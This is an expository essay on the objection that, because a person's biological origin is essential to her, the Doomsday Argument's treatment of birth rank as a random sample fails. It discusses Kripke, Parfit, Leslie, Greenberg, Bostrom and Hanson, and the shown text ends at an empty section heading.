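# The origin-essentialism objection to the Doomsday Argument and its replies

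## The Doomsday Argument and the idea that a person's origin is essential

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, her position in the order of all human births, and concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence about asteroids or nuclear war suggests. It requires her to treat herself as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live.

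One objection to the Doomsday Argument comes from the philosophy of identity. You grew from a particular sperm and egg, and on a widely held view, nobody who grew from a different pair could have been you. If that is right, you could not have been born at just any point in human history, and it is unclear why your living now rather than at another time should be evidence of anything. The objection has no standard name, and "origin-essentialism objection" is only a description of its source. The philosopher John Leslie answered a form of it in 1996, and Mark Greenberg gave a well-known statement of it in 1999.

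### The argument and its arithmetic

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the Doomsday Argument. Later writers, including Monton in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), cite Carter's 1983 paper on the anthropic principle and biological evolution. But according to Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Carter did not publish on the doomsday reasoning itself. Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea, was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Richard Gott published his own version in 1993, which leaves out whatever else we know about humanity's prospects. Leslie's version, which is the relevant one here, includes that knowledge.

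Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (Few) or 200 trillion (Many). You think about the threats to human survival, feel fairly optimistic, and give Few a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.05 and Many a credence of 0.95. You have not yet taken into account your birth rank, which is roughly 60 billionth because about 60 billion humans were born before you.

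How probable is that rank on each hypothesis? If you are a random sample of 200 billion people, the probability that you are the 60 billionth is 1 in 200 billion. If you are a random sample of 200 trillion, it is 1 in 200 trillion. These two figures are likelihoods, meaning probabilities of the evidence on the supposition that a hypothesis is true. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, combines them with the starting credences:

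P(Few | your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

Your credence in Few therefore rises from 5% to 98%. Your initial odds were 1 to 19 against Few, and your rank is a thousand times likelier on Few than on Many, so the new odds are 1,000 to 19 in favour. The final credence depends on the starting credence. Someone who gave Few only one chance in a thousand would end up at about 50%. But the shift is towards Few whatever the starting credence, and Leslie claimed only that there is such a shift.

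Bostrom's chapter compares this with drawing a ball from an urn. A coin toss decides whether you get an urn with ten numbered balls or one with a million. If you draw ball number 7, you should be more than 99.99% sure that you have the small urn, because a 7 is 100,000 times more likely to come from it than from the large one.

Nobody disputes the urn calculation, but some dispute the step in the Doomsday Argument that sets the likelihood of your rank at 1 divided by the number of people who will ever live, as if you were a ball drawn from the urn. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, calls the principle behind this step the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under the SSA, you should reason as though you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is whatever set of observers you count yourself among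 for this purpose, which in the example above is all humans, past and future.

SSA has some intuitive support. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, you are one of a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them painted blue on the outside and ten red. It seems right to be 90% confident that your cell is blue, whether a lottery put you there or the laws of physics did. A second experiment, the Incubator, is closer to the doomsday case. A machine creates one person in cell 1, then tosses a fair coin and creates ninety-nine more people, in cells 2 to 100, only if it lands heads. You wake in a cell without knowing its number. Your credence in heads is 50%, and your credence that you are in cell 1 is 1% if the coin fell heads and 100% if it fell tails. Then you step outside and see that you are in cell 1. By Bayes's theorem, your credence in heads should fall to 1/101, or just under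 1%.

Bostrom says that SSA is a rule about what to believe and does not require that a random process put you where you are. The objection is most intuitive, though, if you suppose that one did. A hand drawing from an urn could have picked a different ball, but it is less clear that you could have been a different human.

### Could you have had a different origin?

Origin essentialism, or the necessity of origin, is the view that a thing could not have had a different origin. Its modern source is Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave in January 1970. Kripke adapts an example about Queen Elizabeth II, asking whether this very woman could have been the daughter of Mr. and Mrs. Truman. By parents he means the people whose bodies supplied the sperm and the egg, so adoption and transplants are irrelevant. He allows that the Trumans might have had a daughter who closely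 resembled Elizabeth, and even that this daughter might have become Queen of England while everyone took her for the child of other parents. But he holds that she would have been a different woman, because "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object."

Kripke's reason comes from how we ordinarily think about what might have happened to someone. We take the actual history of the world up to some moment and imagine it going differently from then on. Elizabeth might have become a pauper, or someone might have switched her with another baby. Each of these alternatives branches off from a history that includes her actual beginning. If we change the beginning itself, nothing is left that makes the imagined person *her*. Ballarin (2022), in *On the Genealogy of Modality*, finds the core of this thought in Kripke's passing phrase "given the woman", because we can ask how her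 life might have varied only once we have a particular woman to ask about.

Kripke admits that this rests on reflection and that many people won't be convinced at first. In a footnote he offers something closer to a proof. Suppose somebody makes table B from one block of wood and, at the same time, table D from another. B and D are distinct, and Kripke holds that distinct things are distinct in every possible situation, so D would not have been B even if nobody had ever made a table from the first block. Vance, in *Origin Essentialism*, restates this with fertilised eggs. If you could have come from my egg-and-sperm pair as well as your own, there should be a possible situation in which both pairs develop and both of the resulting people are you, which is absurd. I find it hard to see this as decisive, because a reader who doubted the conclusion has an obvious place to resist the argument.

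The proof assumes that the table made from the second block alone would be the same table as D in the situation where both exist, but a doubter can reject this assumption.

Vance describes another difficulty, which starts from a small concession. Surely your fertilised egg could have contained one different atom and still been yours. But that altered egg could then have differed by one more atom, and enough such steps lead to an egg that shares no atoms with the original. Some philosophers reject the necessity of origin altogether. Maung (2020), in *Epistemic Possibility and the Necessity of Origin*, lists several, including Geoffrey Madell, who takes identity to lie in the subject's point of view, and Penelope Mackie, who holds that the same individual could have had an entirely different set of properties. Ballarin also concludes that origins are not necessary. An objection based on Kripke's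 view therefore relies on a popular but contested claim.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit makes the more cautious claim that if a person had not been conceived within a month of the time when she was conceived, she would in fact never have existed. A month later there would have been a different egg, and almost any delay means a different sperm. Parfit quotes a woman who, he says, overlooked the answer "No one" when she speculated about who we would have been if our parents had married other people.

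Parfit deliberately says only that this is in fact true, not that it is necessarily true, so that people who disagree with Kripke can still accept it. Someone might hold, for example, that Kant was essentially the author of certain books, and that a child of other parents who wrote them would have been Kant. But she will hardly believe that if Kant's mother had remained childless, another couple would actually have had a child who wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Parfit does mention one view on which you really might have been anybody, because a person is a kind of bare soul with no distinctive features. Kant might then have been Parfit, and nobody would have noticed. This view would make the picture of people as balls in an urn almost literally true, but Parfit thinks we should reject it.

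### The objection step by step

Put together, the two halves of the dispute give the following argument.

1. The Doomsday Argument sets the likelihood of your birth rank at 1/200 billion on Few and 1/200 trillion on Many, and this is correct only if you could have been any of the people who exist on each hypothesis.
2. You could not have come from a different sperm and egg (origin essentialism).
3. So you could not have had a different birth rank (birth-rank essentialism).
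4. So, given that you exist, the likelihood of your rank is 1 on Few and 1 on Many.
5. Evidence that is equally likely on two hypotheses gives no support to either, so your credence in Few should stay where it was.

With both likelihoods at 1, Bayes's theorem gives 0.05 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05, so the probability stays at 5% instead of rising to 98%.

But premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because the same sperm and egg can produce a birth at very different times. In July 2025 an Ohio couple had a son, Thaddeus Pierce, from an embryo that had spent 11,148 days in frozen storage, as Newsday (2025) reported. The embryo was one of four from 1994. Doctors transferred one of the others at the time, and it became a girl who is now in her thirties, according to Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant*. If the doctors had chosen Thaddeus's embryo instead, he would have had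 the same origin but been born some thirty years earlier, with a birth rank lower by roughly four billion. Such births are no longer so unusual. In September 2026 a Greek woman had a daughter from one of her own embryos after 22 years in storage, according to AP's *After tragedy, a Greek couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo* (2026). Both births are consistent with Parfit's claim, which concerns the date of conception.

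Suppose one more child had been born in a remote village three thousand years ago and had died the same day, leaving the rest of history unchanged. Everyone born since, including you, would have a birth rank one higher, but you would still be the same person.

Birth-rank essentialism is thus much stronger than anything in Kripke, but the objector doesn't need it. Everyone born up to now is the same on both Few and Many. Monton notes that if the two hypotheses differed about the present population, we could in principle find out which was wrong by checking the population figures. They differ only over the people born after the 200 billionth, who exist on Many but not on Few. So the objector can replace premise 3 with the weaker premise that you could not have been any of those later people.

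To see that this is enough, suppose that you could have had any of the first 200 billion ranks, all equally probable, and none of the later ones. The likelihood of your actual rank is then 1/200 billion on Few. It is also 1/200 billion on Many, because the extra 199.8 trillion people add no ranks that you could have had. The equal likelihoods cancel, so the probability of Few stays at 0.05. The same result follows for any other likelihood that is the same on both hypotheses.

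This weaker premise is also much closer to what Kripke and Parfit defend. At about 130 million births a year, the 200 billionth birth is roughly a thousand years away, and the people born after it will come from sperm and eggs that do not exist yet. On Kripke's view you could not have been one of those people, while on Parfit's you would not in fact have been one, which may be all the objector needs. Someone might have frozen your embryo for a thousand years, but that possibility is too remote to change the calculation much.

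Monton's paper supplies another reason to prefer the weaker premise, although he does not discuss origins. He shows that the Doomsday Argument can run without knowledge of birth rank. It needs only some property that you know you have and that the same number of people should have on either hypothesis. His example is having been alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute in April 2002. By SSA, the probability that he is the person with that property is again 1/200 billion on Few and 1/200 trillion on Many, and the probability of Few again rises to 0.98. Monton could obviously have been somewhere else during that minute, so a proof that his birth rank was essential to him would not affect this version. The claim that he could not have been one of the later people counts against both versions.

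### Two senses of "could have been"

The repaired objection still needs a step from a claim about what could have happened to a claim about likelihoods, which in the Doomsday Argument are credences. Philosophers distinguish metaphysical possibility, which concerns what could have been true regardless of what anyone knows, from epistemic possibility, which concerns what may be true for all a given person knows.

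Kripke's own example is the planet Venus. People once gave the name "Hesperus" to a bright body they saw in the evening and "Phosphorus" to one they saw in the morning, and it took an empirical discovery to learn that the two were the same planet. Kripke argues that Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus, since that would require Venus not to be Venus. People could have given those names to two different bodies, but then at least one of the bodies would not have been Venus. An astronomer who had not yet made the discovery could still reasonably have doubted that Hesperus was Phosphorus, because her evidence did not settle the matter.

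Mathematics gives an even clearer example. Nobody has computed the digit in the 10^30th decimal place of pi, but whatever it is, it could not have been anything else. The sensible degree of confidence that it is a 7 is still 10%, and it would be strange to say that the probability must be 0 or 1 because the digit is necessary.

The same holds for origins, as Kripke says. He sees no contradiction in an announcement that Elizabeth was in fact the Trumans' daughter, and we can imagine discovering this. But he denies that she could have come from anyone else if she really did come from the king and queen. Maung develops the point with an invented case in which Rosie grows up believing that Olivia and Simon are her genetic parents, then learns that she came from donated sperm and a donated egg. If Kripke is right, there is no possible world in which Rosie is their genetic child. But before they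 told her, this was epistemically possible for her, and she could have assigned it a probability.

So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, or from its weaker replacement, without a further principle linking necessity to credence. The simplest such principle is that anything that could not have been otherwise deserves a credence of 1, and the digit of pi is a counterexample. An objector can reply that the doomsday case is different, because you know roughly when you were born but do not know the digit. In the Incubator, you do not know your cell number until you see it, whereas in the doomsday case you usually have to imagine not knowing your rank and ask what you would then have believed about it. Bostrom considers this exercise sometimes useful for clarifying one's credences. He also finds significant differences between the Incubator and the doomsday case, and concludes that until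 someone bridges them, the attempt to support the Doomsday Argument by this analogy is inconclusive.

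## Leslie's answers in "The End of the World" (1996)

Leslie's book *The End of the World* combines a defence of the Doomsday Argument with a survey of the dangers facing humanity. In *The end is nigh*, an article from the same year, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% after considering those dangers in the light of the argument. An increase that large is justified only if you may treat yourself as a random human, so Leslie needs to answer the objection that you could not have been born at another time. He argues mostly through thought experiments, and in the best known one the people involved could not have changed places.

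### The emerald case

On page 20 of the book, Leslie describes an experiment in which three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, when a completely different set of people is alive, five thousand of them each receive one. You have an emerald and know the plan, but you do not know which century you live in. Leslie thinks you should bet on the later one. If everyone with an emerald bet that way, five thousand people would win and three would lose.

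If you are equally likely, for all you know, to be any of the 5,003 recipients, your credence in the later century should be 5,000/5,003, or about 99.94%. This doesn't require that you could have been any of them. Suppose you are one of the three. Your parents lived in the earlier century, and on Kripke's view nobody conceived centuries later from another sperm and egg could have been you. It would still be unreasonable for you to feel certain that you live in the earlier century, because you don't know which century you are in. For the same reason, nobody in the experiment can follow the rule "Be certain of whatever century you necessarily live in."

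Bostrom points out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that counting winners does not quite settle the matter. He discusses the prisoners in painted cells, but the point also applies to the emeralds. A rule that listed the recipients by name and gave each the correct century to bet on would make all 5,003 of them winners, more than Leslie's policy does. But nobody in the experiment knows enough to pick this rule out from the many others that match names to centuries differently.

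Bostrom's better argument is that the wrong credence would expose the recipients to a guaranteed loss as a group. They all have the same relevant evidence, so suppose they all have the same credence *p* that they live in the later century. Each will then buy or sell, for *p* dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if she lives in that century. A bookmaker who sells everyone a ticket collects 5,003*p* dollars and pays out 5,000. If he buys a ticket from everyone instead, he pays 5,003*p* and collects 5,000. One of these trades makes the recipients lose money as a group unless *p* is 5,000/5,003. The calculation doesn't depend on how they came to be in their centuries.

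The emerald case is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that you may reason as a random member of a group only if you could have been any other member. It is weaker evidence that the Doomsday Argument is sound.

### Where the analogy is weak

All 5,003 recipients exist whichever century you are in, so you know how many people there are but not your place among them. In the Doomsday Argument, the uncertainty is about how many people there will be.

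This matters in a variant of the experiment where a fair coin decides whether the five thousand later people receive emeralds. Three people in the earlier century still receive them, and you then learn that you live in that century. If you reason as though you were a random recipient, the probability of being early is 1 if there are only three recipients and 3/5,003 if there are 5,003, so your credence that there are only three should rise from 50% to 5,003/5,006, which is again about 99.94%.

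Leslie's bet-counting does not support this answer. If the three early people all bet that nobody will receive an emerald later, they are either all right or all wrong, depending on the coin. An early recipient who says "I would have been one of the three however the coin fell" can accept even odds on the coin without guaranteeing a bookmaker a profit. This altered experiment is much closer to the choice between Few and Many, where the early people exist on both hypotheses and only the existence of the later ones is in doubt.

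The other difference is that you know roughly when you were born. Leslie also uses a case in which you have forgotten your birth rank and then learn it, but it is hard to say what this forgetting would involve. *The Doomsday Argument* sets three conditions for an imagined state of ignorance that could convince a sceptic. In that state, you must not know your rank and the argument's credences must seem reasonable to you. Learning your rank must then bring you back to the evidence you have now. Bostrom compares this ignorance with not knowing whether there have ever been clouds in the sky. You might never have been outdoors, or you might not know what condensation is, and what else you should believe depends on which. It is hard to imagine someone who can estimate the risk of nuclear war but has no idea whether she was born before the invention of writing.

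Bostrom tries to meet the conditions with an example involving aliens. Suppose scientists find strong evidence that the universe contains a million intelligent species much like ours. You would then have no idea of your rank among all observers. If later evidence showed that humans were alone after all, you would learn that your rank was about 60 billion. This need not produce the doomsday shift, because you would have known all along that you were about the 60 billionth *human*. You could have confined your credence to the overall ranks that fit this fact, and then the news would favour neither Few nor Many.

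### From "this person" to "a human observer"

Leslie also describes the evidence without asking where you in particular could have been. Greenberg, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1999, quotes him as saying that "a human observer" would be unlikely to find himself alive now if thousands of billions of people were still to come. Leslie adds that the only probability that matters is how likely a person is to be alive in the 20th century once it is "granted that one had in fact been born into the human species".

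In the objection, the evidence is a fact about a particular person, who could not have been one of the later people. Leslie's evidence is instead that someone who is human finds herself among the first 60 billion or so, and his calculation doesn't require that anyone could have been somebody else. If we take into account only that she is human, the probability of this is 60/200, or 30%, on Few and 60/200,000, or 0.03%, on Many. The ratio is a thousand to one, as in the original calculation, so the credence in Few again rises from 5% to 98%.

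But "a human observer" is ambiguous. If it means *some human or other*, the probability is 1 on both hypotheses, because somebody was bound to be the 60 billionth human in either case. To get 30% and 0.03%, it has to mean a human about whom we consider only the fact that she is human. Leslie justifies thinking of yourself in this way with a principle he stated in 1990, that without evidence to the contrary you should think of your position "as fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom regards the SSA as a more exact version of this principle. Leslie thus replaces a claim about who you could have been with a rule about what to believe. This answers the part of the objection that concerns identity, but the rule still needs a defence, and the emerald case supports it only where the number of people is known.

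### Only those who are born

The words "granted that one had in fact been born" also rule out the suggestion that we can escape the doomsday conclusion because a long-lasting human race offers more chances of being born, which makes up for the improbability of being born early in it. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, quotes Leslie's reply from page 23. If only ten people would ever be born, Leslie says, you should not be especially surprised to find yourself among them, because "only those who are born can ever find themselves as anything."

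Leslie had given a fuller version in *Mind* in 1992, which *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) quotes. In an ordinary lottery, the same number of people exist whether or not they get tickets, so having a ticket may suggest that there were many tickets. Leslie thinks birth is different, and that it would be wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with better hopes the more bodies there were going to be.

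This passage bears directly on the identity objection. If souls waited for bodies, much like the featureless souls that Parfit describes and rejects, you could literally have been born at any time. Leslie also rejects this picture, so he cannot be relying on it when he asks you to reason as a random human.

He does need the reply itself, as a case from Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, makes clear. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, but only one if it lands tails. You find yourself alive. According to Bostrom, Leslie would say that your credence in heads should stay at 50%, since the people God did not create never find themselves anywhere. If you now learn that you were the first person created, your credence in tails rises to 10/11, for the same reason as in the Incubator. But suppose that merely being alive had already made heads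 ten times as probable as tails. Learning that you came first would then bring you back to 50%, and there would be no doomsday shift. (Leslie would judge differently if God tossed the coin a great many times, because most of the people actually created would then owe their existence to heads.)

Lampton objects that your rank, once observed, is simply a fact that sets a lower limit on the total number of humans but no upper limit. He gives every possible total the same prior probability and finds that, after the update, a total between 10^11 and 10^12 is as probable as one between 10^17 and 10^18. This does not refute Leslie, because the higher range contains a million times as many numbers and so began a million times more probable. For the two ranges to end up equally probable, the evidence must have favoured the lower one by a factor of a million.

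A more troublesome question for Leslie is why you should grant only "that one had been born". You could equally grant that you were born from a particular sperm and egg, and then your early rank would be no surprise on either hypothesis.

### Traits that give away the century

Leslie had already addressed a general form of this complaint in his 1992 paper. The complaint is that you should not reason as if you might have any birth rank, because you know much more about yourself than that you are human. For example, you can read English and you know that nuclear weapons exist, which makes it very unlikely that you were among the first humans.

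According to Kopf and colleagues, Leslie answers that Carter was right to identify the observer only by characteristics uncorrelated with birth order. They find this plausible and suspect that this kind of reasoning would be impossible without it. They also admit that equal probabilities for every rank are unrealistic once the observer has special characteristics. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is an awkward example because it places the observer in a particular period and also bears directly on how long humanity will last.

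The sperm and egg you came from are about as closely tied to your birth order as any characteristic could be, except in the occasional case of a frozen embryo. Under Leslie's rule, you should therefore leave them out when calculating the likelihood of your birth rank, whether or not they are essential to you.

Bostrom defends a similar view in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his book. If you did not know whether Sweden or the United States had more people, finding that you were Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden did. Bostrom holds that learning your genome sequence, or your family tree seven generations back, would not weaken that evidence, because these facts have no bearing on the size of either population.

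Leslie discusses genes on pages 222 and 223 of the book, using a thought experiment in which somebody rears three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which sex had the larger batch. Leslie says you should be almost certain that it was the female one. If you began with even odds, your credence should be 5,000/5,003. He explicitly rejects the reply "My genes are female, so I have to observe myself to be female". That reply is very close to the identity objection, because the sperm normally determines a person's sex and a different sperm would have produced somebody else.

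His verdict seems right, but an objector can accept it. There are 5,003 people in either case, and you don't know whether five thousand of them are women or only three. Being a woman is evidence because the number of women differs between the two possibilities, whereas the number of people among the first 200 billion humans is the same in Few and Many. To match the doomsday case, the experimenters would have to rear three women in every case and toss a coin to decide whether to rear five thousand men as well. A woman who then said her genes would have put her among the three either way would be in the same position as the early recipient in the altered emerald experiment.

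## Greenberg's objection and Bostrom's replies, 1998 to 2002

Bostrom gave the core of his answer to the identity objection a year before Greenberg published his version of the objection. In August 1998, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson were debating the Doomsday Argument on the Extropians mailing list, and they disagreed partly about what a person could have been. Hanson said that nothing could have been *exactly* him unless it was born when he was and then did everything he did. But he could also imagine being born in 1400 or being a chimp, and he saw no point where such imagining had to stop. He said he could have been a rock, because the atoms in his body could have formed one. In *Re: Doomsday Example*, Bostrom (1998) agreed about the atoms but denied that the rock would have been Hanson.

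### Forgetting instead of being someone else

On 24 August Hanson remarked that supporters of the Doomsday Argument seem to want to say "I might have been some other human", which at first struck him as rather metaphysical. Bostrom replied the same day that this wording is "only shorthand". We can instead suppose that Hanson is still Hanson but has forgotten certain facts, and ask how probable he would then find it that he lives at a particular place and time. This removes the conflict with Kripke, because forgetting when he was born does not change Hanson's origin.

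Bostrom had called the replacement "quite simple", but Hanson disagreed. The amnesia would have to leave him recognisably Robin Hanson but unable to tell that he wasn't a Martian living in 2200. He found it very hard to believe that anyone could forget so much and still be the same person. He also didn't see why the beliefs of this "poor hypothetical creature" should matter to him.

Bostrom withdrew the word "simple" the next day and offered a milder case. If you don't know the exact hour of your birth, you should spread your credence over the hours that fit what else you know. If you once knew the hour, forgot it and then learned it again, you should return to the beliefs you held before you forgot. If you don't, you had failed to take something into account. Bostrom thought that people who have not heard the Doomsday Argument have made this kind of mistake about their birth rank. He conceded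 that the method gradually breaks down as the forgetting gets more extreme, as with the Martian. Birth rank falls awkwardly between the two cases, because forgetting it without forgetting other things too is as hard as forgetting whether there have ever been clouds.

### Greenberg's review

Greenberg's review of Leslie's book appeared in the London Review of Books on 1 July 1999. He accepts the inference from urns and asks what makes it valid. In his version, an urn contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls, and drawing ball 3 supports the smaller number. But if balls 11 to 100 are heavier and always sink out of reach, ball 3 is equally likely to be drawn in either case, so drawing it favors neither number. Greenberg uses the heavy balls to show that the inference needs random selection. They are also a good analogy for the later people in the identity objection, who exist if Many is true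 but whom you could not have been.

He then argues that nobody has selected you at random from the whole of human history. We are "necessarily alive" at the time we consider our position in it, he says, so the procedure leaves out everyone who isn't alive now. Even if the present is a random time, picking a random moment in history favours people from thinly populated periods, so it isn't a way of picking a random birth rank. Similarly, if you throw a dart at a map of England and pick whoever is nearest, you will probably pick someone in the countryside, although most English people live in towns. A reader, Tom Buscher, doubted that the time was random. In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (1999), he suggested that any species with a sufficiently sophisticated culture would think of the Doomsday Argument fairly early in its career.

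Greenberg states the identity objection in a single sentence, writing that it is "not at all obvious" that there is an appropriate sense in which you could have been born at a different point in history. If you could not have been, your living now is equally likely on both hypotheses and supports neither. He doesn't mention Kripke or offer a theory of identity. He next argues that the Doomsday Argument fails even if you could have been born at any time.

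### The dilemma

This further argument depends on what Greenberg calls the "in-the-pool" condition. If the urn holds either 10 or 100 balls, but the ten could be any ten of the hundred, ball 3 has only a 1 in 10 chance of being in the smaller pool. The probability of drawing it is then 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100, if there are ten balls, and also 1/100 if there are a hundred, so drawing it is no longer evidence for either number of balls. Greenberg concludes that a selection can support the smaller pool only if the selected item would certainly have been in that pool too.

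Suppose, then, that you could have had any birth rank with equal probability. If Many is true, you are an arbitrary one of 200 trillion people, at most one in a thousand of whom would have existed if Few had been true, so you can't assume that you would have existed on Few. If your chance of existing on Few was one in a thousand, the probability that you exist and have your actual rank is 1/1,000 × 1/200 billion = 1/200 trillion, the same as on Many.

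If you would certainly have existed on Few, you must be one of the early people who exist whichever hypothesis is true, so your early rank was no more likely on Few than on Many. Greenberg's dilemma is that your birth rank cannot be random if your existence on Few is guaranteed. You have to give up either the randomness or the guarantee, and the probability of Few does not rise in either case.

Greenberg had pressed Leslie on this in a public exchange. By Greenberg's account, Leslie insisted that we need to consider only the actual course of history, in which you definitely exist. Leslie's answer was that your place in history is "exceptionally early" if a vast number of people come after you, whether or not you could have been one of them. Greenberg thinks this begs the question, because if you had no chance of any other rank, calling it unlikely that you are exceptionally early is just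 calling it unlikely that most humans are still to come.

He also points out that the urn inference doesn't depend on earliness. If an urn contains your name and either 19 or 39 others, and yours is the 20th drawn, this favours the smaller number, even though 20th is in the middle of 40. He is right, since the likelihood of that draw is 1/20 with 20 names and 1/40 with 40. But this is an objection to Leslie's explanation of the inference, and a defender of the Doomsday Argument can drop the word "early" and refer only to likelihoods.

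### Chances, credences and Leonardo da Vinci

In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) complains mainly that Greenberg does not distinguish credences from objective chances. Bostrom agrees that your chance of being born with a given rank was not the same for every rank. He doubts that such a chance is well defined at all, since it would presumably change as events unfolded and reach 1 for a single rank when you were born. The SSA concerns only how confident you should be of having a certain rank, supposing that a certain number of people exist.

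Greenberg points out that Florida can have a higher death rate than Georgia even if everyone would be safer living there, because Florida has more old people. He takes this as a warning against inferring an individual's probability from a proportion in the population. Bostrom calls the example true but irrelevant, because the SSA is not about individual chances. Someone who knows her age should use it in estimating her risk of death, but the example doesn't tell us what credence she should have if she knows nothing that distinguishes her from the others.

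Bostrom finds an ambiguity in the claim that we are necessarily alive now. If you are considering your place in history at a certain time, you must be alive at that time. But you can think "I am alive in 1999" and be wrong, so you can also be unsure about it. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* adds that if people at other times are in states of mind you can't distinguish from your own, you have no good reason to give zero credence to being one of them. This is a convincing answer to the idea that logic alone removes everyone else from the pool. It is less convincing for someone who knows what century it is, because Bostrom's reason for including the others was that you might be one of them.

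Greenberg has a related objection to the labels "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed". Both are defined relative to the time of whoever considers them, so that person's position relative to them is always the same. Bostrom's remedy is to use fixed totals for the number of humans who will ever live, such as 200 billion and 200 trillion. A person who learned that her birth rank was 300 billion would then know that the smaller total was false. An observation about one's place in history can therefore lower the probability of an early end, which Greenberg denies.

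Bostrom replies most directly to the identity objection in a short section called "How could I have been a 16th century human?" in the same chapter. He answers that the SSA does not imply that you could have been one. It makes no assumption about whether there is a possible world in which you are Leonardo da Vinci, or even one of your own contemporaries. Including these people in your reference class commits you only to certain conditional credences. You can therefore accept everything Kripke says about origins and still accept the SSA.

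Bostrom (1999), in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, had already tried to show that this kind of reasoning needs no special facts about persons. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or one if it lands tails. One more person, the bookie, exists either way. By the SSA, your probability of being the bookie is 1/11 on heads and 1/2 on tails. If you learn that you are the bookie, your credence in heads should therefore fall from 50% to 2/13, or about 15%. Bostrom then describes the same case in terms of brains, which avoids having to suppose that one brain could have been another. There are either eleven brains or two, one of them labelled "the bookie", and the question is whether that label belongs to the brain with a particular recent history.

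This removes the talk of alternative identities, but the figures 1/11 and 1/2 still come from the SSA. Bostrom says in the paper that the assumption is "not trivial", and asks how there can be a random sample when no physical process has selected one. The bookie is also in much the same position as we are, because she exists however the coin falls, just as the early humans exist on both Few and Many. Someone who thinks we learn nothing from being early will probably think that she learns nothing from being the bookie.

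### The amnesia case

Bostrom's positive argument for spreading credence evenly develops the forgetting scenario he had described to Hanson. In it, you have forgotten your birth rank. A reliable person tells you that the total number of humans is either 200 billion (Few) or 200 trillion (Many), and that a quantum event with a 50% chance of each outcome determined which. You therefore give Few and Many a credence of 0.5 each.

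Next, suppose that the total is 200 billion. You have no reason to think you are any particular one of these people rather than another, so your credence that you are the 60 billionth should be 1 in 200 billion. By the same reasoning, it should be 1 in 200 trillion supposing the total is 200 trillion. You then learn that you are the 60 billionth, and by Bayes's theorem your credence in Few rises from 50% to about 99.9%.

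Bostrom adds that your credence in Few has to rise by some amount. For all you knew, your rank might have been above 200 billion, and learning that it was would have reduced your credence in Few to zero. If learning of a lower rank could not raise your credence, you would know in advance that finding out your rank could only count against Few, which would be incoherent.

The amnesia case, like the digit of pi, shows that you can be uncertain of a necessary truth. Even if your birth rank is essential to you, you can't give it a credence of 1 while you have forgotten it. You also can't use the weaker claim that you could not have been one of the later people, because for all you know you are one of them.

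Bostrom replies that it doesn't matter that you have not actually forgotten your rank. Someone who forgets her rank and relearns it has the same information as someone who knew it all along, so the two should have the same credence. Bostrom had made a similar point in his 1996 paper, where he argued that how long you have had a piece of evidence is irrelevant if you have not yet drawn all the consequences from it, as you presumably had not before you heard of the Doomsday Argument.

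The principle that the two people should agree is hard to dispute, but it does not determine which of them should change her mind. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, uses it in the opposite direction. He argues that being alive with amnesia is already informative. Suppose you wake up hung over in a hotel room and remember only that you are a musician on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as much time in hotels as the others. Half of all musicians' hotel days therefore belong to people with lasting careers, so your credence that you are one of them should be 50%, not 25%.

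Hanson thinks that someone who has forgotten her place in history should likewise become more optimistic about humanity. Learning that she is early would then only return her to her original credence. In Bostrom's example, her credence in Few should, on Hanson's view, be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, during her amnesia and rise to 50% when she learns that she is early. Both views respect the principle, but Bostrom's requires the person who never forgot to raise her credence in Few from 50% to 99.9%.

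Bostrom replied on the list that this calculation assumes that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, an assumption he later called the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). He said that neither he nor most other people had believed this before hearing of the Doomsday Argument. The hotel example doesn't establish the SIA, because musicians of both kinds exist and you know how many of each there are, whereas the later humans don't exist if Few is true.

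Hanson's essay also uses a small model to show where the doomsday shift comes from. In a simplified version, one possible universe contains one human, another contains three, and a third contains seven humans and posthumans. Each has exactly one human at time 3, and you know that you are that human. If you first gave the three universes equal credence, each still has a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose that a full description of the world must also include which person you turned out to be, and that you divide each universe's probability equally among its inhabitants. The human at time 3 gets all of the first universe's probability, a third of the second's and a seventh of the last's. The probability that there is only ever one human rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1/7), or about 68%. Hanson gives 72%, which seems to be a slip. An amnesiac needs credences about which person she is, but it is less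 obvious that everyone else does. In his closing message, Hanson was still not convinced that descriptions of the world should include who we turned out to be.

### Samples from the people who exist

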